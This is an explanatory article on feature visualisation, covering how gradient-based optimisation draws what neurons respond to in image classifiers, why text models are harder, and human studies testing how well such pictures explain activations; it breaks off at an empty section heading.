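# Why neurons are easier to visualise in image networks than in text networks, and what researchers use for text instead

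## Background: neurons, inputs and what a picture of a neuron requires

Feature visualisation is a method for finding out what a single neuron in an artificial neural network responds to. An algorithm starts from an arbitrary input, usually random noise, and changes it a little at a time to raise the neuron's value. A person then looks at the finished input and tries to say what is in it. Researchers developed the method mainly on networks that classify photographs, where the finished input is a picture, often of something ordinary like fur, a ball or a cat's face. Networks that take in text have proved harder to study this way. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) wrote in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that nobody before them had successfully applied the idea to a language model. Understanding where the difficulty might come from requires knowing what goes into each kind of network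 and how a neuron gets its value.

### Neurons, activations and gradients

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers and computes further numbers from them in layers, each layer from the one before, until the last layer gives an answer, for instance one score for each class of object. A neuron is one of the numbers along the way, which the network computes by a fixed rule. In the plainest case the rule multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple bending function φ:

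$$a = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result *a* on a given input is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 60 million of these trained numbers, according to *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015). None of them is labelled, so anyone who wants to know what a neuron is for has to work it out from which inputs give it a high activation and which do not.

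The gradient of an activation is a list with one entry for every input number. Each entry is the rate at which the activation changes as that input number increases and the others stay fixed. For a small enough step, changing every input number in proportion to its entry raises the activation more than a step of the same size in any other direction. Feature visualisation uses this gradient to change the input while the weights stay fixed, whereas training uses gradients to change the weights for fixed inputs.

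Suppose a neuron computes the brightness of one pixel minus the brightness of the pixel to its right, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Its gradient is (1, −1), so brightening the left pixel and darkening the right one increases its activation. If both pixels start at 0.5, the activation is 0. One step of size 0.1 changes the pixels to 0.6 and 0.4 and raises the activation to 0.2. After four more steps, the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and this pair is a complete picture of what the neuron responds to. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the method, gives the general rule that, among inputs of a fixed overall size, the one that activates a first-layer neuron most is proportional to the neuron's weights.

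This shortcut doesn't work in higher layers, because the gradient there changes as the input changes. The algorithm has to recompute the gradient after every step, since each one is reliable only near the input it was computed for.

### How a picture and a sentence enter a network

An image enters an image network as a grid of brightness values. The network that Yosinski and colleagues studied takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, with one value per pixel for each of three colours, or 154,587 numbers in total. The only preprocessing is to subtract the average of the training images, pixel by pixel, so that zero stands for the typical brightness at that spot.

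Before a network can process text, a program cuts it into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. That number is only an index, so token 5,012 is not "more" of anything than token 5,011. The network uses it to look up a row in a large table. The row, a list of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers, is the token's embedding, and all the arithmetic that follows works on embeddings.

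Looking up a row in a table has no gradient, but *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on feature visualisation for language models, describes an equivalent calculation that has one. The calculation represents the token as a "one-hot" list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the table gives the same row as the lookup, and the multiplication has a gradient with respect to every entry in the list, including the zeros for all the other tokens.

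### Three designs: convolutional, recurrent and transformer

A convolutional network, the usual design for images when this line of research began, slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, applies a filter with weights 1 and −1, the same subtraction as in the two-pixel example, to an image of 6 by 8 pixels whose middle four columns are black and whose other columns are white. The output is 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the image is turned on its side, the output is 0 throughout, because this filter detects only vertical edges. In a working network, the filters are learned during training rather than written by hand. Because each filter runs over the whole image, it produces a grid of neurons with identical weights, one for each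 position. This grid is called a channel. The fifth convolutional layer in Yosinski and colleagues' network has 256 channels of 13 by 13 neurons, or 43,264 neurons in total, and one of those channels responds to human and animal faces. Pictures loosely described as showing a neuron are often pictures for an entire channel.

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it, and it widens with depth. A neuron that takes in a 2 by 2 patch of other neurons, each of which takes in an overlapping 2 by 2 patch of pixels, depends on nine pixels. After many layers the field can be wider than the image. Araujo and Sandler, in the instructions for a program that calculates receptive fields, give 3,039 pixels in each direction for a late layer of the image classifier Inception-ResNet-v2. However, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*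 (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed that the pixels' influence follows a bell curve, so only a fraction of the theoretical field has any real effect. The features that neurons respond to grow along with the field. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Google Research blog post announcing a Distill article of the same title, describes the order in the classifier GoogLeNet as edges first, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

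A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at each step. In the notation of Dive into Deep Learning's *Recurrent Neural Networks* the update is

$$h_t = \varphi(x_tW_{xh} + h_{t-1}W_{hh} + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the current item, $h_{t-1}$ is the state left over from the step before, and the two *W*s are tables of weights that stay the same at every step. Each entry in $h_t$ is a neuron. Without the middle term this would be the ordinary layer of neurons described earlier. The textbook's example is a network that learns to predict the next letter of the word "machine". After "m", "a" and "c" it ought to predict "h", and its hidden state at that moment depends on all three letters, although only the "c" has just come in. So a neuron in this network can have one value on a "c" in one word and quite another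 on a "c" elsewhere.

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, gives every token position a hidden state of its own. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the GPT-like version. The state at a position starts out as the token's embedding, and each layer then adds to it twice. The first addition comes from attention. An attention head compares the state at the current position with the state at every position up to and including it, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of those states, after a further multiplication, to the current state. This is how information travels from earlier tokens to later ones. The second addition comes from the feedforward neurons, which work within a single position. Each of them multiplies the state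 by its own list of input weights and passes the sum through a bending function, and the resulting activation determines how much of a second fixed list the layer adds back into the state. After the last layer the network converts the state into a probability for every possible next token. A feedforward neuron's only input, then, is the state at one position, but attention has by that time mixed earlier tokens into that state. (Many papers call this running hidden state the residual stream.)

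### Two ways of asking what a neuron responds to

Erhan and colleagues set out both of the approaches that researchers still use. The simpler one is to run a dataset through the network and keep the inputs on which the neuron's activation is highest. These are the neuron's top examples. The alternative is to build an input from scratch, by looking for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho} a(x)$$

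that is, for the input *x* of some fixed overall size ρ that gives the highest activation. Nobody can try every input, so an algorithm follows the gradient upwards from a starting point, and in general it can promise only a local peak. The general name for this is input optimisation. Papers on images mostly speak of feature visualisation or activation maximisation, and Thompson and colleagues of "dreaming", but the idea is the same.

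Top examples are real inputs and easy to collect, but they are hard to interpret. Erhan and colleagues point out that there is no obvious rule for how many to keep or how to combine them, and that perhaps only part of each input drives the activation, which is hard to determine by inspection. If the nine best photographs for a neuron all show a dog on grass, the neuron may respond to the dog, the grass or both. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the Distill article, argues for optimisation because an input built by optimisation separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause in the dataset. It also concedes that a dataset shows more variety, including inputs that excite the neuron only moderately, whereas optimisation tends to return one extreme case.

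The two methods can give different answers about the same network. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose nine top images show dog faces and no flowers. When they pointed a camera at a scene with a flowered blanket, the channel responded to the flowers too, and its optimised pictures partly show this. This is a single channel, chosen because it was interesting, so it doesn't show how often the methods disagree, but it is a reason not to rely on top examples alone.

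### Five conditions for a useful optimised input

An algorithm can find an input that activates a neuron very strongly but doesn't help a person understand the neuron. For an optimised input to explain a neuron, five conditions must hold. They apply to networks with any type of input, and they are easiest to use as questions.

1. Can the input change in small steps? A gradient describes what happens close to the current input. An algorithm that follows it needs usable inputs nearby, and then more of them near those, all the way up.

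2. Is there a cheap way to keep the result close to real inputs? High activation alone is a poor guide. Yosinski and colleagues describe what unrestrained optimisation does to images as a collection of "hacks", such as extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns, which raise the activation without looking like anything in a photograph. Something has to hold the search near inputs that the network might actually receive, and it has to cost little, since the search may apply it at every step. What counts as "close to real" depends on the kind of input; for text, Thompson and colleagues use fluency.

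3. Can a person read the result at a glance? Erhan and colleagues made this an explicit assumption of their techniques, which suppose that inputs "can be displayed and are meaningful for humans", and they tested on nothing but images. Speed matters here because of the numbers involved. A researcher with 43,264 neurons in one layer cannot spend an hour puzzling over each.

4. Does the neuron respond to a local pattern that is present all at once? If so, the finished input can consist of that pattern and little else. If the activation depends on things that lie far apart, or on the order in which they arrived, the input has to contain the whole run-up, and the reader has to find out which parts of it matter and how they hang together.

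5. Does the neuron have one meaning? There is some reason to expect it. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the bending function acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons likelier to carry a meaning of their own than arbitrary mixtures of neurons would be. Yet the Distill article shows a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. The word for such a neuron is polysemantic, and neurons like it are why some researchers have moved on to sparse features, directions in a network's activations that are meant to carry one meaning each.

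Small steps and closeness to real inputs matter only when an algorithm builds the input. Top examples from a dataset are already real inputs, and finding them takes no gradient, so researchers may still be able to search for them when a network can't be used for optimisation. A neuron is difficult for both methods if it has three unrelated meanings or depends on something forty words back.

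## Image classifiers: drawing the input a neuron responds to

Much of what researchers have learned from optimised pictures comes from one image classifier, GoogLeNet, which many papers call InceptionV1. It learned to sort photographs into classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training rewarded only the right class label and did not specify what the neurons inside the network should respond to, so researchers have to discover by experiment that a neuron responds to curves or to fur.

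### From small patches to photographs

The experiment is a search for the image $x$ that makes

$$a(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

as large as possible. Here $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation, $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a photograph, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The algorithm usually starts from random noise and follows the gradient as before, often for thousands of steps. It gets each gradient by working backwards through the network's arithmetic, from the activation to the pixels.

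In 2009, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step instead of using a penalty. They kept its size (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) at the average for their dataset. They trained three-layer networks without convolution on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on 12 by 12 patches of natural images. For a given neuron, nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a third-layer neuron's activation can have more than one peak. Some of the pictures looked like rough digits and others like corners. On 20 by 20 patches, however, the search no longer settled on one pattern. They suspected that the method had worked only because their images were so simple, though they expected convolutional networks to make it usable on larger images.

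Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this method to an image classifier they had trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They visualised neurons in the last layer, where each neuron gives the score for one class, so they knew in advance what each picture should show. They penalised the squared norm of the image, $R(x)=\lVert x\rVert^2$, and started from an all-zero image, which for this network represented the average training photograph. The resulting pictures were understandable, and each showed several aspects of its class at once.

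Simonyan and colleagues maximised a class's score rather than its probability, a choice that has lasted. A classifier's final step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. They chose the score because a class's probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall. If the only classes are dalmatian and tabby, and each has a score of 2, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the tabby score to −2 raises dalmatian's probability to 98%, but the image needn't have become any more like a dalmatian. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got better pictures by maximising scores, but they offered a second explanation, that the softmax may simply be harder to optimise through.

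Most of that article's pictures maximise the sum over a whole channel. These pictures tend to repeat a pattern across the image because every position counts towards the total.

### An edge filter worked by hand

A first-layer neuron needs no search at all. Take a filter that detects vertical edges:

$$w=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The neuron multiplies each of nine pixels by the weight in the same place and adds up the products. A pixel value of zero is mid-grey, negative values are darker and positive values are brighter. The sum equals $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta$, where θ is the angle between the filter and the image, each treated as a list of nine numbers. If the image must have length 1, only the angle can vary, and the sum is largest when the angle is zero, which means the image is a positive multiple of the filter. The filter's length is √6,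 since six of its entries are 1 or −1. The image that maximises the sum is therefore $w/\sqrt6$, with entries of about −0.41, 0 and 0.41, and its activation is 6/√6 = √6, or about 2.45. On a screen, this image is a dark column, a grey column and a bright column, the same pattern as the filter.

Other images of length 1 produce weaker responses. An image with the edge in a single row and grey elsewhere gives √2, about 1.41, and an evenly bright patch gives 0.

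With a penalty in place of a fixed length, the answer is the same picture at a different contrast. The gradient of $w\cdot x-\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$ is $w-2\lambda x$, which is zero at $x=w/(2\lambda)$. The loop gets there from any start. With steps of size η it replaces the image by

$$(1-2\lambda\eta)\,x+\eta w$$

With η = 0.1 and λ = √6/2, which gives the final image a length of 1, each step keeps about 76% of the existing image and adds a tenth of the filter. After twenty steps, less than 0.5% of the original noise is left.

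Deeper neurons have no such formula, because bending functions sit between them and the pixels. The commonest, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Imagine three pixels *p*, *q* and *r* in a row and a second-layer neuron that responds to a bright pixel between two darker ones:

$$a=\max(0,\,q-p)+\max(0,\,q-r)$$

The picture starts at (0.4, 0.5, 0.65). The middle pixel is darker than the right one, so the second term is zero and stays zero under small changes. The gradient is (−1, 1, 0), which doesn't show that the right pixel matters. Two steps of 0.1 lead to (0.2, 0.7, 0.65). The middle pixel is now the brightest, so the second term is positive and the gradient becomes (−1, 2, −1). From here on, the algorithm darkens the right pixel too. One long step along the first gradient would have left that pixel unchanged. GoogLeNet has many layers of this sort, and *Feature Visualization*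 used 2,560 steps per picture.

### Where the noise comes from, and how to remove it

On a deep network, the plain loop covers the image with fine repeating patterns, known as high-frequency noise because the brightness alternates every pixel or two. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to adversarial examples, images that fool a network with changes a person would hardly notice. It traces the patterns to two common building blocks of convolutional networks, though this explanation is admittedly partial.

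The first cause is the stride. Many layers move a filter two pixels at a time to reduce computation. A filter three pixels wide then covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each lie under two positions of the filter, so they receive two contributions in the backward calculation, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 receive only one. Each step therefore adds a faint alternating pattern to the image, which builds up over thousands of steps. The second cause is pooling. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and as Simonyan and colleagues worked out, the gradient then flows back only to the place that value came from.

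The most direct remedy is to penalise fine detail. The total variation penalty, in its simplest form, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, while a row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, with a single edge, has a total variation of 1. The penalty mainly suppresses noise, but it also discourages edges, which may be what the neuron responds to. Blurring the image after every step has much the same effect and the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which blurs but preserves edges, is slightly better. In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues combined several penalties of their own and got more recognisable pictures than earlier work had.

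Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. If stripes one pixel wide excite a neuron, moving them one pixel to the side swaps the bright and dark stripes, which may inhibit the neuron instead. Averaged over many random shifts, the gradient for such stripes largely cancels. A one-pixel shift barely changes a dog's ear forty pixels wide, so the gradient for the ear accumulates. Small movements are enough; for its pictures, *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels at every step.

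The article's main technical contribution was to have the algorithm adjust the waves that make up a picture instead of its pixels. Any picture is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and the Fourier transform computes how strong each one is. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have related values (next to a pixel of blue sky there is usually more blue sky), whereas the strengths of the waves vary more or less independently. The algorithm therefore changes the wave strengths, on a scale that gives every frequency equal weight, so that a step of a given size alters the broad waves a lot and the fine ones only a little. It treats colours similarly, using correlations measured in the training photographs. These changes leave the peaks where they were but alter which direction is steepest, and so which peak the search is likely to reach. The algorithm produced pictures faster and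 they looked much better, though Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were not certain whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also steer it away from noise.

A learned prior is stronger still. A second network, trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image, generates the pictures, and the algorithm adjusts those numbers. The results look more like photographs than those of any other method. But if the picture for a neuron has whiskers, a reader can't tell whether the classifier responds to whiskers or the second network just tends to draw them on cats.

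### VITAL: matching real images instead of maximising

These remedies work less well on newer and larger classifiers. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) show pictures full of repeated fragments from both the Fourier method and MACO. MACO is a later refinement that fixes the strength of every wave at its value in a typical photograph and adjusts only the waves' positions. Görgün and colleagues attribute the repetition to maximisation itself, because a channel that responds to one dog's face responds more strongly to twenty.

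VITAL starts with a set of reference images. For a class neuron these are random photographs of the class, and for an inner neuron they are the image patches that activate it most. The program records the activations of the channels in a few layers on the references, then changes a new image until its activations have the same distribution. It compares two distributions by sorting each one and matching the values in order, largest to largest. If a channel has activations of 9, 1 and 8 at three positions in the new image, and the references typically have one strong response of 6 and two weak ones of 1 and 0, the program pairs 9 with 6, 8 with 1, and 1 with 0. The biggest mismatch is the second strong response, so the gradient reduces that one most, which is how the method removes surplus faces.

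Grass may activate many channels in photographs of birds, even though it is irrelevant to an inner neuron that responds to beaks. When visualising inner neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the neuron's response. Generating an image takes about 40 seconds for a class and two to three minutes for an inner neuron.

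Görgün and colleagues then used CLIP, a separate network that matches images with descriptions, to identify the class each picture was meant to represent. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which CLIP's top choice was correct.

| Network | Design | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | convolutional | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
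| DenseNet121 | convolutional | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | vision transformer | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | vision transformer | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

The gain is very large, and the 58 people in the user study also preferred VITAL's pictures. It is less clear how much the class pictures reveal about the class neurons. The quantity VITAL minimises has no term for the target neuron's activation. The target influences the picture through the choice of references and, for inner neurons, through the relevance scores. A picture built to share its features with photographs of zebras will look like a zebra even if the zebra neuron relies on the stripes alone. On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures more often than real photographs, which suggests that they show very typical examples. VITAL thus makes pictures more legible but loses some of optimisation's main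 advantage, which is separating what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. For inner neurons, the relevance scores are meant to restore that advantage, so the method depends on how good those scores are.

### What appears at each depth

The examples below show GoogLeNet's progression from edges to parts of objects in more detail. They come from *Feature Visualization* and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a long study of one family of channels.

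| Layer | Examples of what its channels respond to |
|---|---|
| conv2d1 (second layer) | edges |
| conv2d2 (third layer) | small nested curves; edges with short lines sticking out like the teeth of a comb |
| 3b | longer curves, each channel at its own angle |
| 4a | spirals; fur; the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle |
| 4e | cats' faces, together with cars |
| 5a | balls of several kinds |

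Later layers combine motifs from earlier ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) followed the weights from layer to layer and described circles built from curves, and dogs' heads built from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Several early channels respond to a coarse pattern on one side and a fine pattern on the other, which puzzled the researchers until they noticed that the edge of an object in front of a blurred background looks like that.

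A single optimised picture can mislead. For channel 143 in layer 4a, the basic method drew what looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. *Feature Visualization* then optimised several images together and added a diversity term, which lowers the total when the images resemble each other. To measure resemblance, the program multiplies the activations of every pair of channels position by position, adds up the products, and compares the resulting tables between images. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The channel's top examples also fit this pattern, including a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, used a similar search to find which changes to an image leave a neuron's activation high.

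The diversity term also revealed the polysemantic neuron mentioned earlier, channel 55 in layer 4e. The two articles that discuss it both list cats' faces and cars among the things it responds to, but the first adds foxes and *Zoom In* adds cats' legs, so interpretations of even a famous example vary a little. The diversity term can also introduce errors, since the pressure to make images differ can add stray details such as eyes. Channels like this one are a serious obstacle to tracing how a network works, because if a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

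### Curve detectors: the best-supported case

The strongest evidence that an optimised picture describes a channel correctly comes from ten channels in layer 3b. Olah and colleagues claim that these channels respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each channel at its own orientation, and give seven arguments for this. *Curve Detectors* tests most of these arguments in detail, mainly on channel 379.

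Optimisation produces curves every time, even with a diversity term. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation, so curves cause these channels to respond. But the picture shows only what produces extreme activations, and a channel might respond to something else at moderate activations, which are far more common. Channel 379 is active in 11% of cases, usually weakly.

So Cammarata sorted more than 800 dataset images by hand, drawn from all levels of activation, without seeing the activations. His categories were curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, and curve in an opposing direction. The labels lined up well with the activations, and curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the channel's total activation. The article explains the rest as noise and labelling mistakes. Cammarata had begun to see afterimages after hundreds of curves, and attribution pictures reveal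 faint curves in many images he had marked as unrelated. That check isn't wholly independent, because the attribution pictures are optimised pictures too. It did rule out the mistake of taking channel 379 for a clock detector, which is tempting because many of the images that activate it most strongly are photographs of clocks.

The researchers then rotated photographs that excite one curve channel. As its activation fell, the activation of the channel for the next orientation rose, and this pattern continued through a full rotation. They also drew artificial curves, the best of which raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changes of colour or brightness made little difference. Angles and straight edges at the right orientation had a weaker effect.

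The last three arguments are about the weights and need no pictures of the channel. The weights from an earlier, cruder curve channel to a later one form a 5 by 5 grid, and the strong positive ones lie along a curve. The channels in the next layer that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves. Finally, the researchers set weights by hand, following their account of how the network detects curves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the handmade channels with the trained ones on artificial curves and finds similar activations across a range of radii and orientations.

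Olah and colleagues concede that a rare second meaning is still possible. The artificial curves also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The team planned to spend a week on this family and spent months, although they say that their first look at the optimised pictures and top examples had already given them the basic answer. Only one member of the team labelled the dataset pictures, and only for one channel. Even so, a different reading would have to explain the drawings, the rotations and the handwritten weights as well as the pictures.

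Neighbouring polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, had kept researchers from extending this work to the rest of the layer. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) revisited the early layers with sparse autoencoders and found that at least some neurons nobody had been able to interpret contribute to interpretable sparse features.

### Is convolution what makes it work?

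Convolution is an obvious possible explanation for why all this works on images, because its filters are local and local patterns make tidy pictures. Researchers can test this explanation on image networks without a stack of convolutions and on networks that apply convolution to words.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The original design, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), turns each patch's pixels into an embedding with a single matrix multiplication and adds a learned code for the patch's position. Attention can then combine information from the whole image even in the lowest layers, so early neurons aren't limited to responding to small features.

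In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied the usual loop to such networks, starting from noise and using a total-variation penalty, random shifts and random colour changes. They first optimised images to activate keys, queries and values, the numbers that attention heads use to compare patches and carry information between them, and got static. When they switched to the feedforward neurons, the pictures became readable, and they repeated this on 38 models. Within one network, with the same pixels as input, the choice of neuron determined whether the pictures were legible. They hypothesise that keys, queries and values have to pack several meanings into each entry because these lists are shorter. The network they mainly studied has 3,072 feedforward neurons per patch but only 768 numbers in each of the other lists.

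The pictures also follow the familiar order, from textures to parts to whole objects. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) finds that vision transformers tend to represent colours and patterns in early layers and objects in late ones. Most of the neurons are also local, which shows that a network can learn locality from photographs without having it built in. For example, one neuron's optimised picture looks like gravel, and in a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, the neuron is active on the patches of gravel but not on the lizard. Only the last layer is different, because there the information spreads to all patches. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the final classifying step, which normally reads one special token, to single image patches, it was right 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% for the intact network.

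The results from *VITAL* fit this. In the table above, the networks with the most and least recognisable Fourier and MACO pictures are both vision transformers, and the three convolutional networks fall in between. These figures concern class neurons and rely on CLIP to judge recognisability, but they don't suggest that convolution makes a picture recognisable.

Convolution makes visualising neurons easier. An early filter covers only a few pixels, so its picture is small and shows only the pattern. Since the same filter is applied at every position, one picture can stand for an entire channel. Vision transformers lose the first advantage but keep the second, because they apply the same weights to every patch. Erhan and colleagues' digit networks had neither advantage, but their pictures were readable as long as the images were tiny. But the strides and pooling that usually come with convolution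 cause part of the noise.

Convolutional networks for text also have local filters and shared weights, but their input has no pixels. A filter slides along the sentence, covering a few neighbouring words, and a pooling step keeps its highest activation anywhere in the text. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) found in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* that these filters detect short word sequences. A single filter may respond to several groups of sequences with different meanings. The description of what a filter detects is therefore a set of phrases that someone has to read and sort.

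The edge-filter calculation also works for these filters. If a filter covers three words and each embedding has 300 numbers, the filter has 900 weights, and the input of length 1 that excites it most is its weight vector divided by that vector's length. The edge filter's nine weights can be displayed as a dark column beside a bright one, but these 900 numbers don't form a recognisable picture, and generally none of the three embeddings they make up belongs to a word.

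## Tests of how well the pictures explain image networks

Anyone can check the edge filter's picture against its nine weights, but there is no equally simple check for a neuron deep inside GoogLeNet. A picture that shows fur may still be a poor guide to which photographs activate the neuron. Since 2020, researchers have tested such pictures, first by asking people to predict activations from them and later by measuring the activity they produce inside the network. The pictures are informative, mainly about a neuron's most extreme activations, but they are generally no more informative than ordinary photographs and often less.

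### Predicting activations from pictures and photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people understood what channels in GoogLeNet respond to. Participants saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very little, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Their only clues were reference images, some with extremely high activation and some with extremely low activation. These were optimised pictures, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, in some trials and photographs in others.

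Ten participants got 82% of answers right with optimised pictures and 92% with photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With no reference images, they were close to chance. On the trials they got right, they were more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that the photographs helped more.

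They also tested whether the pictures in publications make the method look better than it is. Participants did slightly better on channels the researchers had picked for being easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a second experiment with 23 people, those with experience of convolutional networks did no better than those without. When shown nine high-activation and nine low-activation images, the 23 participants got 72% right with optimised pictures and 91% with photographs. With one high-activation image and no low-activation ones, they got 64% and 73% right.

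One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage in a test about photographs. For example, the curve detector's top examples include many clocks, so someone could correctly choose a clock as the more activating of two new photographs while wrongly thinking that the channel detects clocks. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of explaining a network is to understand how it behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but the main argument for optimised pictures was that they separate what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it, and this experiment doesn't test that.

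Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test this causal understanding. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square covering part of it. In one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. If a channel responds to a dog's eyes and not to the grass around the dog, a person who knows this should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

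The 323 online workers in the experiment got 67% right with optimised pictures and 60% with no reference images. They scored 66% or 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and optimised pictures, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, did only slightly better. The crude rule of choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object would have scored 63% without any reference images.

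So optimised pictures gave no measurable advantage at what they are supposed to do well, but the test may not be sensitive enough to detect a small one. All four kinds of reference image raised accuracy by only six or seven percentage points, and even the blurred photographs, which nearly reveal where the important patch is, did no better than the rest. A square of fixed size can also hide too much or too little. Accuracy varied widely between channels, and people tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

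### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to understand, since having more neurons reduces the need for each to carry several meanings. To test this, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two of the networks had learned from 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, mostly channels, and 76,000 passed their quality checks.

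None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were slightly harder. With photographs as reference images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Optimised pictures helped less than photographs for every network. The gap was smallest for a version of the classifier ResNet-50 that is hard to fool with adversarial examples, where optimised pictures worked much better than in the ordinary version. This fits the idea that the noise in optimised pictures is related to adversarial examples.

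The comparison of pictures across networks is not entirely even, because researchers developed the method largely on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but they couldn't revisit every choice. They thought there was no generally accepted method for vision transformers, and they chose not to use Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure because they found one of its steps hard to justify.

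Their most worrying result came when they made the test photographs less extreme. The two photographs had originally come from the very ends of the channel's range. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on the larger collection, the researchers also tried pairs in which the strong photograph activated the channel more than about 99% of photographs did. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised pictures as the explanation, and it also fell sharply with photographs. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so the researchers saw no sign that the channel was doing something different at the extreme. People had learned little about how it behaved below that level. Cammarata had tried to fill this gap for one curve detector by sorting hundreds of photographs from all levels of activation.

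Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later found a flaw in the task. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they replaced the high-activation reference photographs with ones from the middle of the channel's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. Participants should have scored 50%, as they would by guessing, but they got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still use the low-activation photographs to work out what the channel does not respond to and eliminate the wrong answer.

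This undermines the ranking of networks. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%, but the vision transformer was about 27 points above its new baseline and ResNet-50 only about 23. It matters less for the comparison between pictures and photographs. When Borowski and colleagues showed only high-activation images, participants could not use low-activation images to rule out an answer, and photographs still helped them more than the pictures did.

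### The route a picture takes through the network

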